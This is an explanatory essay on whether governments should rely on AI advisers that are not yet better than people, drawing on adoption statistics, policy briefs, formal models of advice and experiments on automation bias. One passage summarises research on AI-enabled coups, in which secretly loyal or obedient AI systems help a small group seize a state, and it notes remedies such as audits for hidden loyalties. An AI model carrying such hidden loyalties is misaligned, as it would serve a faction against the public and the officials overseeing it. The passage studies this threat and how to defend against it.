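# When Governments Should Take Advice from AI That Is Not Yet Better Than People

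## The question and the arguments for adopting early or waiting

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast storms, summarise documents, score the risk that a person will reoffend and draft text for officials. In the United States, the White House budget office's inventory for 2025 listed 3,611 uses in 56 federal agencies, about half of them already deployed or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies often adopt such systems before anyone has shown that the systems do the work as well as the people they assist. When should a government do that, and when should it wait? The answer depends more on the particular task than on AI in general, because a system may be better than nearly every specialist at programming and still be untested on immigration casework.

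### Advising and deciding

An AI adviser is an AI system whose output informs a decision that a person or public body formally makes. A program that stops a benefit payment without an official's involvement is therefore not an adviser. Al Amir (2026), in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, describes a system of 32 AI assistants that the United Arab Emirates Cabinet approved on 2 September 2026. The assistants analyse policies and legislation, estimate their effects and make recommendations to ministers. The ministers make the decisions and can override the system by deciding against its recommendation.

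An adviser can become the decider in practice without any change in the law. *Governing with AI*, a 2026 University of Ottawa policy brief by Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues, reports that Spanish police followed an algorithm's risk score in 95% of cases of gender-based violence. The brief interprets this as a sign of overreliance, or automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. That may be right, but the figure alone isn't enough to establish it, because officers would also agree with the score that often if it were usually correct and they had reached the same view themselves. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing what the officers would have decided without the score, and whether they were right in the 5% of cases where they overrode it.

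Staff shortages can also remove the human decision. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT and security manager at the US Agriculture Department, who told a conference that his agency no longer had the resources to keep a person checking AI's work. He wanted the tools to "do the work, and then report back to us", with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the network. Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection disagreed, comparing this to giving a gun to a child, where whoever hands it over is still responsible for the consequences. Rojas was talking about IT systems, where monitoring may catch many mistakes, but it is harder to see what would catch a mistake in refusing an asylum claim.

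Even a tool that recommends nothing can influence a decision through the information it shows the official. Turobov and Coyle (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, used four AI methods to read 63 United Nations texts and found no technical criterion for choosing among the methods. Officials' options range from pasting a document into a chat window to running a script that processes a whole archive with a commercial model. These options differ in speed, cost, depth and oversight, and the choice among them affects the evidence on which the government will act.

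### Four meanings of "better than people"

Whether an AI adviser is better or worse than people depends on which people it is compared with. It might be compared with the best expert in the field or with the average official who does the job. *The Best Available Human Standard*, an October 2023 essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, recommends comparing it with whoever is actually available, because many people have nobody available at all. Another option is to compare an official who has seen the AI's advice with the same official without it. The baseline is what would happen without the AI, which may mean relying on an expert, relying on an overworked official, or having no advice at all.

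Whether a government should use an AI system can depend on what the system is compared with. Suppose a relief office has 100 claims for flood damage, of which 60 are valid. The best specialist would rule correctly on 95 of them, an average caseworker with time to read the files on 85, and an AI system on 80. By either human standard, the office should not use the system. But this month every caseworker is busy, and the office would otherwise pay all the claims unread, which is correct for the 60 valid ones. Compared with that, the AI makes 20 more correct decisions.

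Now suppose that a caseworker does have time, and sees the AI's recommendation on each claim. The AI errs on 20 claims and the caseworker on 15, though mostly on different ones:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker right | 70 | 15 |
| Caseworker wrong | 10 | 5 |

The caseworker and the AI agree on 75 claims, 70 of them correctly, and nothing prompts the caseworker to look at those again. They disagree on the other 25. If the caseworker settles *k* of those disagreements correctly, the final score is 70 + *k*, which can range from 70 to 95. The caseworker would score 85 by always keeping the first judgement, 80 by always deferring to the AI, and about 82 or 83 by tossing a coin. A caseworker who can tell who is right in 20 of the 25 scores 90, which is better than either the person or the AI alone, a result researchers call complementarity. An adviser less accurate than the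 official can therefore improve the official's decisions or make them worse, and formal models of advice show when each happens.

The help actually available is the most favourable of these baselines to AI and the easiest to abuse. An agency that dismisses its caseworkers and then compares the AI with having no adviser will find the AI better, although it could have kept the caseworkers. Even when no other adviser is available, an AI may not be worth using. One that ruled correctly on only 55 of the flood claims would do worse than paying everybody. One Useful Thing made the same reservation in 2023 about education, health care and mental health, where many people had no expert to turn to but AI could not yet do the work well or safely.

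### The case for adopting early

In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) argues that British policymaking is often a weak baseline for judging AI advice. Laura Gilbert used to direct the Incubator for AI at 10 Downing Street, which builds AI tools for the civil service. She writes that she more than once watched four men from the same school make a policy overnight, over pizza and beer, to be announced in the morning. Her longest example is Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform of the probation service that the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014 without a pilot. It paid 21 private companies by results, but reoffending data takes two years to arrive and cannot be attributed to a single provider, so the ministry could not adequately measure what it was paying for. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, the number of offences per reoffender rose by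 22%, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

Her other, smaller case is from April 2022, when the same ministry told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents". Gilbert found no polling on whether the public minded the word, and she presumes that the decision-makers had not read the sixty years of research on how labels affect offenders. She acknowledges that this research is mixed, and she knows of no study showing that the word "resident" reduces reoffending.

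Gilbert chose these cases to make a point, so they do not show how common such failures are. They also differ in how much an AI adviser could have helped. In the prison language case, the evidence existed but apparently went unread, and a tool that finds and condenses research might well have brought it to the right officials' attention. In the probation case, the ministry went ahead despite objections from its own staff, so it might have disregarded an AI's advice too.

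The ordinary case lies between those extremes, with officials who would use evidence if they had time to find it. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026), from the British innovation charity Nesta, describes policymakers who make consequential decisions under time pressure, with limited information and little capacity for analysis. Nesta has been testing a tool that searches and summarises policy research with users including 40 at the Department of Health and Social Care.

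Another argument for adopting early concerns the position a government will be in some years from now, rather than the decisions it faces today. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, argued that the US federal government was falling behind the private sector and would fall further. Her evidence was indirect. For instance, private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts, which left civilian agencies furthest behind. The long-standing causes are scarce technical staff, slow procurement, outdated systems, and little reward for officials who risk trying something new, and she expects them to persist. If AI progress accelerates, a government that stays a fixed number of years behind will have a growing gap in what it can do.

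Vaintrob sees three dangers in this gap. First, advanced AI may cause crises that are technically complex and arrive fast, so agencies need to start buying systems and training people before one happens. Second, democratic oversight may weaken as companies gain money and political influence from AI while the officials who should supervise them lack the expertise. It may also weaken as one branch of government adopts AI and outgrows the others. Third, agencies that delay may end up automating in a hurry after a conspicuous failure or a change of priorities at the top. They would then do less testing, at a time when the systems are more powerful and there are fewer suppliers.

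She thinks that either speeding up or slowing down all adoption would do damage, and she points out that no single policy controls adoption across the federal government. She prefers measures that make adoption both faster and safer: better pay for technical staff, simpler procurement, approvals that carry over between agencies, cleaner data, and rules that separate low-risk uses from high-risk ones. She wants safeguards to be few and easy to follow, because agencies under pressure drop the burdensome ones just when they need them. The safeguards she would keep include in-house testing of models for high-stakes work, backup systems with staff able to step in, and agreed red lines for unacceptable uses. She would give priority to the National Security Council and to agencies with a role in AI security, such as the standards institute NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA.

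In case all this fails, Vaintrob proposes two contingency plans. If the government stays largely incapable, others should build substitutes for it, such as independent auditors, institutions in other countries and safety agreements made directly with AI companies. If the government suddenly rushes to adopt AI, it will need teams of experts on standby for agencies to borrow, as well as tools, training and protocols prepared in advance.

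Agencies report using much more AI since she wrote. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by the auditors of the US Congress, found that reported uses of generative AI at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. For 2025, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* gives more than 3,600 uses of AI of all kinds, 69% more than in 2024 and five times the number in 2023. These counts are imprecise because agencies report their own uses and some offices are unsure what to count. Global Government Forum puts the rise in 2025 at 105% because it starts from a lower total for 2024. Part of the growth came from fuller disclosure by NASA, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Private firms have also adopted more AI, so the gap between them and government may be as wide as before.

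The haste that Vaintrob feared may have begun at the Defense Department, which adopted a strategy in January 2026 that puts speed first. In October, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that the department's office in charge of responsible AI use had problems with collaboration and staffing, and recommended defining who does what in the forum meant to resolve such issues.

Her argument strongly supports building the capacity to use AI, but it gives much less support to relying on any particular AI adviser now. An agency can hire testers, repair its data and try parallel running, in which it produces and scores the AI's advice alongside the existing process before any decision depends on it. These steps would provide most of the experience she wants without exposing citizens to the AI's mistakes. However, they take staff time, and the agencies with the weakest baselines have the least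 of it.

80,000 Hours' career profile *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* applies the case for speed to building tools as well as adopting them. It argues that institutions already make grave errors, such as responding slowly to early warnings of COVID-19, and that they will face harder decisions with less time for each if advanced AI compresses a century of progress into a decade. Some AI tools could help, including fact-checkers, forecasting systems, and systems that search for agreements between negotiating parties or verify that each side is keeping its word. But useful technology often arrives late. The technique behind the mRNA vaccines was proven by the mid-2000s, and the vaccines themselves came almost a year into the pandemic. Getting decision tools even a few months sooner could matter if those were the months before dangerous AI systems appeared.

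The 80,000 Hours profile answers several objections. One is that companies may build these tools anyway. 80,000 Hours replies that they may do so too late, and that the market will favour forecasts for traders over forecasts for ministries. Another is that the work might hasten dangerous AI. The reply is that its effect is tiny beside the billions already going into AI, and that a fact-checker carries less risk than a system for strategic planning. A third is that some people would use better forecasts or negotiation to do harm. 80,000 Hours guesses that truly malicious actors are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding. This reply is the weakest, since a few malicious people in high office could be enough to do serious harm, and 80,000 Hours therefore wants the tools to be widely available. It considers work on these tools an immature field and would like to see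 a few hundred more people in it, not thousands. The vaccine comparison also gives a reason to wait, because much of that year in 2020 went on clinical trials, which few people would have wanted governments to skip.

### The case for waiting

Régis and colleagues hold that AI mostly amplifies what is already there. A ministry with muddled rules and fragmented records that buys an AI system will produce the same confusion faster and in a form that is harder to inspect. They point to Michigan, where AI falsely accused nearly 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and to South Korea, which rolled back AI textbooks after readers found factual errors. They also cite an estimate that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate of other projects.

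They advise agencies to start from a public problem rather than a tool. An agency should say whose need it means to meet and what that need is, such as faster or more consistent decisions. It should also check that it has the resources and choose measures that will show whether anything improved. Before automating any part of the process, it should redesign the process with the staff who do the work, because they know the workarounds that keep a bad procedure going. Then it should run a small project and extend it if it works or abandon it if it doesn't. Gilbert, from the other camp, says much the same. Interviewed by Rutkowska in *How to cut through the AI hype and build real solutions*, she answers sceptics by leading with the problem rather than the technology.

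In their brief, Régis and colleagues write that waiting until every risk has gone "would be a mistake", because public services would fall further behind private ones and lose more of the public's confidence. They disagree with Vaintrob about sequence. A full redesign of a benefits system can take years, and she would expect a crisis before it was finished.

Dependence on suppliers is among their main worries. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, control the models, the computing power and much of the expertise, and governments often cannot get the documentation they need to check a system that affects people's rights. The brief proposes that governments buy jointly, as some did with vaccines, and together insist on audit rights and the freedom to move their data elsewhere. Vaintrob argues that governments will lose bargaining power as the industry concentrates, so those that wait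 will sign worse contracts later. Which argument holds depends on the contract. An early purchase strengthens an agency's position if it trains the agency's own staff and allows the agency to leave, but weakens it if it hands the expertise to the vendor.

Staff may also lose their skills, or never acquire them. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 paper from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes a paradox. Officials need expert knowledge to correct an AI draft, especially to notice hallucinations, which are false statements or sources that a language model presents as real. Yet junior officials have traditionally gained that knowledge by gathering and condensing evidence, which language models do much faster. The paper suggests that the civil service reserve some basic tasks for juniors, while trying out apprenticeships under senior officials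 and postings to front-line services. Reserved tasks take up some of the time that the AI was supposed to save. Without some such measure, though, the officials who should check the AI's advice will get worse at it every year, and the agency will become less able to work without the AI, until withdrawing it is no longer a real option.

Advice can also mislead by what it leaves out. The Institute for Government warns that a first draft from a language model may implicitly rank one political principle above another, so the minister never sees the trade-off. This can happen without anyone intending it, but Vaintrob also raises the possibility that officials will come to rely on systems that others have shaped to advance an agenda. A human adviser can slant a brief too, but a single slanted model may serve many offices at once.

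In its extreme form, this worry is about concentration of power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group seize control of a state. Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey them alone, developers could build in hidden loyalties, or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. The argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategic planning, far beyond the systems of April 2025. The proposed remedies include audits for hidden loyalties, several independent suppliers for critical systems, and rules that government AI must not serve partisan interests. Waiting would reduce only some of these risks. Obedient or secretly loyal systems are dangerous once important institutions have deployed them, so a slower rollout limits the harm.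 Waiting does not prevent exclusive access, because a legislature that declines to use AI does not stop a president or a company from using it, and may find them harder to oversee.

The last objection is that nobody may answer for the errors. According to Régis and colleagues, only 35 countries have frameworks for redress when a government AI system harms someone, and public servants increasingly use AI without clear rules on liability. They recommend a procedure like that of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, where a person can object to an automated decision and have a human official make it again. Defenders of early adoption can fairly reply that responsibility was never very clear. Gilbert describes policies whose failures appear only after everyone responsible has moved on. The usual answer is a rule that the official remains responsible, but when the official has three minutes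 per file, the rule only identifies someone to blame and does not prevent errors.

### Which of these claims evidence could settle

Whether an AI adviser beats a given baseline at a given task is an empirical question, and often inexpensive to investigate where there is ground truth, meaning an outcome or correct answer against which to score the advice later. Whether officials decide better with the advice than without it is also an empirical question. A trial can give the advice to some officials and withhold it from others, and include a few deliberately wrong recommendations to measure how often officials catch errors. Time saved is easier to measure but is weaker evidence that the advice helps. Will reports a State Department official's estimate that the department's chatbot saves staff about two hours a week, but that figure doesn't measure the quality of what they write.

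Gilbert's claim about weak baselines can also be tested, if someone draws past policies at random instead of picking notorious ones. The difficulty is that when a policy's results take two years to appear, an evaluator has to wait two years, whether a person or an AI proposed the policy.

Loss of skill would show up in how well new recruits perform without the tool, and dependence on suppliers in what happens when a contract comes up for renewal. Both would take several years to appear, so a six-month pilot will not detect them. An agency that wants to detect them has to record how its staff perform before it introduces the AI, because it cannot reconstruct that afterwards.

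The available evidence can only weakly support or undermine the largest claims. No trial can establish whether early adopters would cope better with an AI-driven crisis, because there have been too few such crises to compare and agencies that adopt early probably differ from the rest in other ways. An audit may find a hidden loyalty in a model, but failing to find one does not prove that there is none. Governments therefore have to decide these questions using arguments and judgements of probability, which reasonable people will weigh differently.

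Some of the dispute is about values rather than facts. In the flood example, the office could have every measurement and still need to decide whether wrongly refusing a family is worse than wrongly paying one, and whether to compare the AI with the staff it has or with the staff it ought to have hired.

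## When a less accurate adviser helps or harms a decision

In the flood example, the AI's recommendations can help or harm the caseworker's decisions, depending on how much of the AI's information is new to the caseworker and how well the caseworker uses it.

### Why free information cannot hurt a perfect reasoner

An official who must act without knowing all the facts can always ignore a free piece of evidence and decide as before. The best way of using the evidence therefore does at least as well, on average, as the best way of deciding without it. This holds even for weak evidence. A perfectly rational official who knows that an adviser is right 55% of the time gives the advice the small weight it deserves. Even good evidence sometimes points the wrong way, though, so using it can make an individual decision worse.

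A source that is nearly useless alone can be very useful when combined with another. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the sick and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy, and they make their errors independently. A flag from one of them, taken alone, raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment, but flags from both raise it to 83.1%.

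To use advice perfectly, though, the official must know how reliable the AI is, how reliable his or her own judgement is, and how far the two rest on the same evidence. Few people know the last of these. Amin and colleagues therefore split the effect of advice into two parts:

benefit of advice = marginal value of the AI's information − cost of misusing it

The marginal value is how much a perfect reasoner with the official's information would improve the decision by adding the AI's. The loss from misuse is the average gap between the decision this reasoner would then make and the one the official actually makes. The equation is exact for squared error and several other common loss measures. Neither part can be negative, so advice does harm exactly when the loss from misuse exceeds the marginal value. The AI's accuracy when it works alone matters only through these two parts, and a model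 can improve on a benchmark by getting better at things the official already knows.

### Overlap and double counting

Amin and colleagues treat the evidence as many small clues, some of which the official sees and some of which the AI uses to produce its output. Overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the official already has. It is close to 1 if the AI and the caseworker read the same claim form, and close to 0 if the AI works from satellite images of the flood that the caseworker never sees.

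The misuse they study is correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's advice as independent of one's own evidence when it is not. For example, a caseworker reads an engineer's report, then counts it a second time when an AI gives a recommendation based largely on the same report.

Suppose an official has to estimate a quantity, such as the cost of repairing a bridge, in some convenient unit. The precision of an estimate is one divided by the variance of its error, and the precisions of independent sources add up. General background knowledge (the prior) has a precision of 1 and the official's own evidence has a precision of 4, so the official's expected squared error is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20. If an AI of precision *a* replaces the official and uses the same background knowledge, the expected squared error is 1/(1 + *a*).

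An official who neglects correlation weights the background knowledge, the official's own evidence and the AI's advice in the proportions 1, 4 and *a*. Write *T* for the total, 5 + *a*, and λ for the overlap. If the three sources really were independent, the expected squared error would be 1/*T*. But the official's error and the AI's have a covariance of λ/4, which adds twice the product of their weights times that covariance, or 2 × (4/*T*) × (*a*/*T*) × (λ/4). The result is

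error = 1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*²

The table gives the error for three AI advisers, all of them less accurate than the official, whose error alone is 0.200.

| Overlap | AI precision | Error of AI alone | Error of official with AI | Error with perfect use of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.208 | 0.197 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.250 | 0.195 | 0.188 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.181 | 0.179 |

A perfect reasoner would gain about 0.003 from the AI in the first row, but the official loses 0.011 by double counting, so the advice does harm. The AI in the second row has the same overlap but is precise enough to help, although it is still worse than the official. The third AI is no more accurate than the first, yet it helps the most because three quarters of its clues are new. An agency that chose an adviser by testing each one alone would pick the second.

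The point at which advice starts to help follows from the error formula. Write *S* for the combined precision of the prior and the official, here 5. Advice helps when

1/(*S* + *a*) + 2λ*a*/(*S* + *a*)² < 1/*S*

Multiplying both sides by *S*(*S* + *a*)² gives *S*(*S* + *a*) + 2λ*aS* < (*S* + *a*)². After cancelling *S*² and dividing by *a*, this becomes *S* + 2λ*S* < 2*S* + *a*, or

*a* > (2λ − 1) × *S*

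Amin and colleagues state this threshold in their Proposition 4. At an overlap of 0.75, the threshold is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so an AI of precision 1 harms the official and one of precision 3 helps. At an overlap of one half or less, the threshold is zero or negative, so any AI helps, however low its precision.

Their other propositions cover stronger systems. At an overlap of 0.75 in this example, an AI with a precision above about 4.6 does better alone than the official does with its advice. Once the overlap passes 0.9, the best arrangement is always either the official alone or the AI alone. They conclude that as AI improves, it eventually becomes better to bypass the person, but this assumes that people never get better at using the advice.

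A possible remedy in this model is to build advisers that supply information the official lacks. Only a quarter of the first AI's clues are new to the official, and their combined precision is 0.25. If the AI reported only those clues, the same weak system would help instead of harming, because the official's error would fall to 1/5.25, or 0.190, even if the official understood correlation no better.

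It is uncertain how far this applies to a real office. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap to future work, but argue that it should stay roughly constant as models improve, as long as the models keep drawing on the same pool of information. A new data source or a change in the official's routine would alter it. An agency could estimate the overlap by having officials write down their own estimates before seeing the AI's, then checking how closely the two sets of errors move together once the truth is known. The threshold also assumes that officials judge the AI's accuracy correctly and misjudge only the overlap. An official who trusts a poor AI too much can do worse with it than without it, even if all its information is new to them.

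### Judging separately and breaking ties

Another way to prevent misuse is to hide the AI's advice from the person who judges first. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that a person and an AI each decide a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. Every final decision therefore has the support of at least one person.

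For a question with two possible answers, let each person be right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *m*. The method gives the right answer if the first person and the AI are both right, or if exactly one of them is right and the second person is too:

accuracy = *hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*mh*

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 60%, the method with the AI is right in 0.42 + 0.196 + 0.126, or 74.2%, of cases. A majority vote of three people would be right in 0.49 + 0.147 + 0.147, or 78.4%. But the vote takes an average of 2.42 human judgements per case, even if the third person votes only when the first two disagree, while the method with the AI takes 1.46.

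The formula simplifies to *h*² + 2*hm*(1 − *h*), which is larger than *h* whenever *m* is above one half. Two officials and an AI that is right more than half the time are therefore more accurate together than a single official, however much better than the AI that official is. To match the three-person vote, the AI has to be as accurate as a person.

Both calculations assume that judges err independently, so that a case that misleads one is no more likely than any other to mislead the next. This is rarely true, because real cases differ in difficulty. In the flood example, a second caseworker who settled 85% of the 25 disputed claims correctly would raise the score to about 91, but disputed claims are probably harder than the rest. The method also misses cases that the person and the AI both get wrong, which make up 12% of all cases when people are right 70% of the time and the AI 60%.

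People with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so a somewhat less accurate machine that makes different ones may be a better second judge than another colleague. Berger and colleagues examined six datasets, covering skin cancer, faked videos, world events and rearrests. In five of them, people's decisions were more similar to one another's than to the machine's. The researchers' method of combining human and machine judgements was more accurate than a majority vote of three people in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28 to 44% fewer human judgements. But the machine alone was more accurate than the method every time, so we can learn little from these results about what a less accurate AI can contribute.

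A second paper, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compares the method with ordinary advice, where one person sees the AI's answer and then decides. It reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Separate judgement with a tie-breaker was more accurate than advice in all ten, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. This included a dataset on classifying book reviews as positive or negative, in which the AI was less accurate than people working alone (84% against 88%).

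The reason is that people usually kept their first answer when the AI disagreed with it. When the AI was right and contradicted a person's first answer, the person switched only 34% of the time, whereas a tie-breaker who had not seen the advice sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI was wrong, advised people did better. They kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The 47% figure also suggests that the AI's errors and people's errors are not independent, because the cases that the AI got wrong were hard for people too. The tie-breaker was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases, and this advantage would shrink with a less accurate AI.

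The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary advice, because the method used a second person as a tie-breaker in 22 to 49% of cases and the advised person had no such help. Berger and colleagues also simulated the method from existing decisions, so its performance in a working office is unknown. Its performance depends heavily on the tie-breaker. When the AI also explained its answers, the method did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time. An agency could use its most experienced staff as tie-breakers, who would then see only the disputed cases.

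### Advice that stops people from looking further

An official who weighs advice perfectly may still decide worse after receiving it, if gathering more evidence takes effort. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a person who receives advice without effort, chooses how much effort to put into gathering more evidence, and then acts. They judge the quality of the final decision without subtracting that effort. The public would usually judge it the same way, because they live with the consequences of the decision but don't do the official's work.

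In their example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 for the 10% of patients who are severely ill, 1 for the 30% with a mild condition, and −3 for the other 60%, whom it harms. Not treating a patient is always worth 0. Without AI, the doctor orders tests and makes decisions worth 0.364 on average. After subtracting the tests' cost of 0.244, the net value is 0.120.

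Now an AI identifies every severe case without error, but can't distinguish mild cases from patients whom treatment would harm. The doctor treats the severe cases at once, which is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.300. Treatment would harm two in three of the remaining patients, and more testing is no longer worthwhile, so the doctor stops testing and treats none of them. The decisions are now worth 17.6% less than before, although the AI made no mistakes and the doctor acted rationally. The doctor's own balance has risen from 0.120 to 0.300, but patients with the mild condition are worse off because testing would have found some of them.

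This is consistent with the guarantee about free information, which concerns the decision-maker's own goals. The doctor wants both good decisions and little testing, and gets a better combination of the two. Chen and colleagues prove that, whatever the payoffs, the effect requires at least three possible states of the world, so it cannot occur when a claim can only be valid or invalid. Many official decisions involve at least three states, such as when an applicant may be eligible, ineligible, or eligible for something else.

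They also show that wherever such harm is possible, making the advice more informative can make decisions worse before it makes them better. Making advice easier to interpret can also make decisions worse. These results are mathematical and involve no human subjects, so they show that the effect is possible but not how common it is. An agency can easily check for it by recording how often its staff request documents, order tests or verify facts before and after it adopts the AI, and by looking at what those checks used to find.

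### What experiments show about reliance

The models do not show how people actually behave with AI advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They came from 74 papers, selected from a search of 5,126. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, the review used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

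On average across the experiments, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The average combines opposite results, depending on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One experiment in the review found both patterns with AI systems that were each right 73% of the time. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81% and people with AI scored 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with AI scored 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

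Newer evidence is less encouraging about weak advisers. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to repeat the 2024 review for generative AI, drawing on 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. The averages are similar, with people and AI together doing better than people alone by 0.53 and worse than the better of the two by 0.35. But this time people improved by a wide margin only where the AI was better than they were. Only 54 of the experiments had measured the AI alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat such comparisons between subgroups as exploratory. They also checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. Still, a ministry whose staff outperform a language model should not assume from the 2024 review that the model's advice will help them.

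Averages also mix cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. Experiments on automation bias isolate the wrong cases by planting errors in the AI's advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises one such experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

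Wrong advice from people can also make decisions less accurate. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI help. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. An interface that lets users accept a recommendation with one click but requires a written justification to override it would therefore probably let more errors through. The evidence on the effect of time pressure is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI.

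An AI's record of accuracy also affects how well people catch its errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people let more errors through when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An adviser that makes visible mistakes may keep its users alert, which is an advantage of weak advisers but little reason to prefer one.

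People also reject good advice, as the low rate of switching in the ten datasets above shows. Kahn and colleagues give a graver example from 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to the researchers, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. In the researchers' own experiment, 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, identified a military target, saw advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then revise their answers. The cadets were less prone to both excessive trust and excessive distrust than 702 members of the public in nine countries. Their training may be the reason, but the experiment can't prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and nobody's life depended on the answers.

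### Asking several AI systems

If one AI adviser is unreliable, an agency might consult several and follow the majority. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority's answer becomes nearly certain to be right as the panel grows, provided the advisers are independent and each is right more often than not. But AI systems tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of them is unlikely to meet the independence condition.

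Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

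Adding more such models cannot raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel answered 72.0% of the questions correctly, and the best single model answered 71.8%. A panel of independent models of the same quality would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered little of the loss.

Other tests also found that models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but when models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with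 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Better models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among the more accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

A panel also affects the person who reads its answers. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters would want to meet again. They saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time. Their decisions about incomes and dating were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but their decisions about reoffending were not, and five advisers brought no further gain.

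Wrong advice did more harm when the advisers were unanimous. On the income task, some participants answered correctly at first, then saw at least two of three advisers give the wrong answer. They kept their own answer 60% of the time when one adviser dissented, but only 21% of the time when none did. Tsuchiya and Baba used simple statistical models as advisers and chose them to differ from one another. Language models that share their errors would be wrong together more often.

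Some disagreement among independent advisers is normal, as *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows, so a split does not by itself mean that the advice has failed. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers disagree with it in about 61% of cases. An agency that keeps every adviser's answer can compare the actual rate of splits with the rate expected from independent advisers. If splits are rarer than expected, even after allowing for easy questions and differences in accuracy, the advisers probably share errors, and their agreement deserves less weight than the same number of independent votes.

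## Hurricane and weather forecasts from AI models

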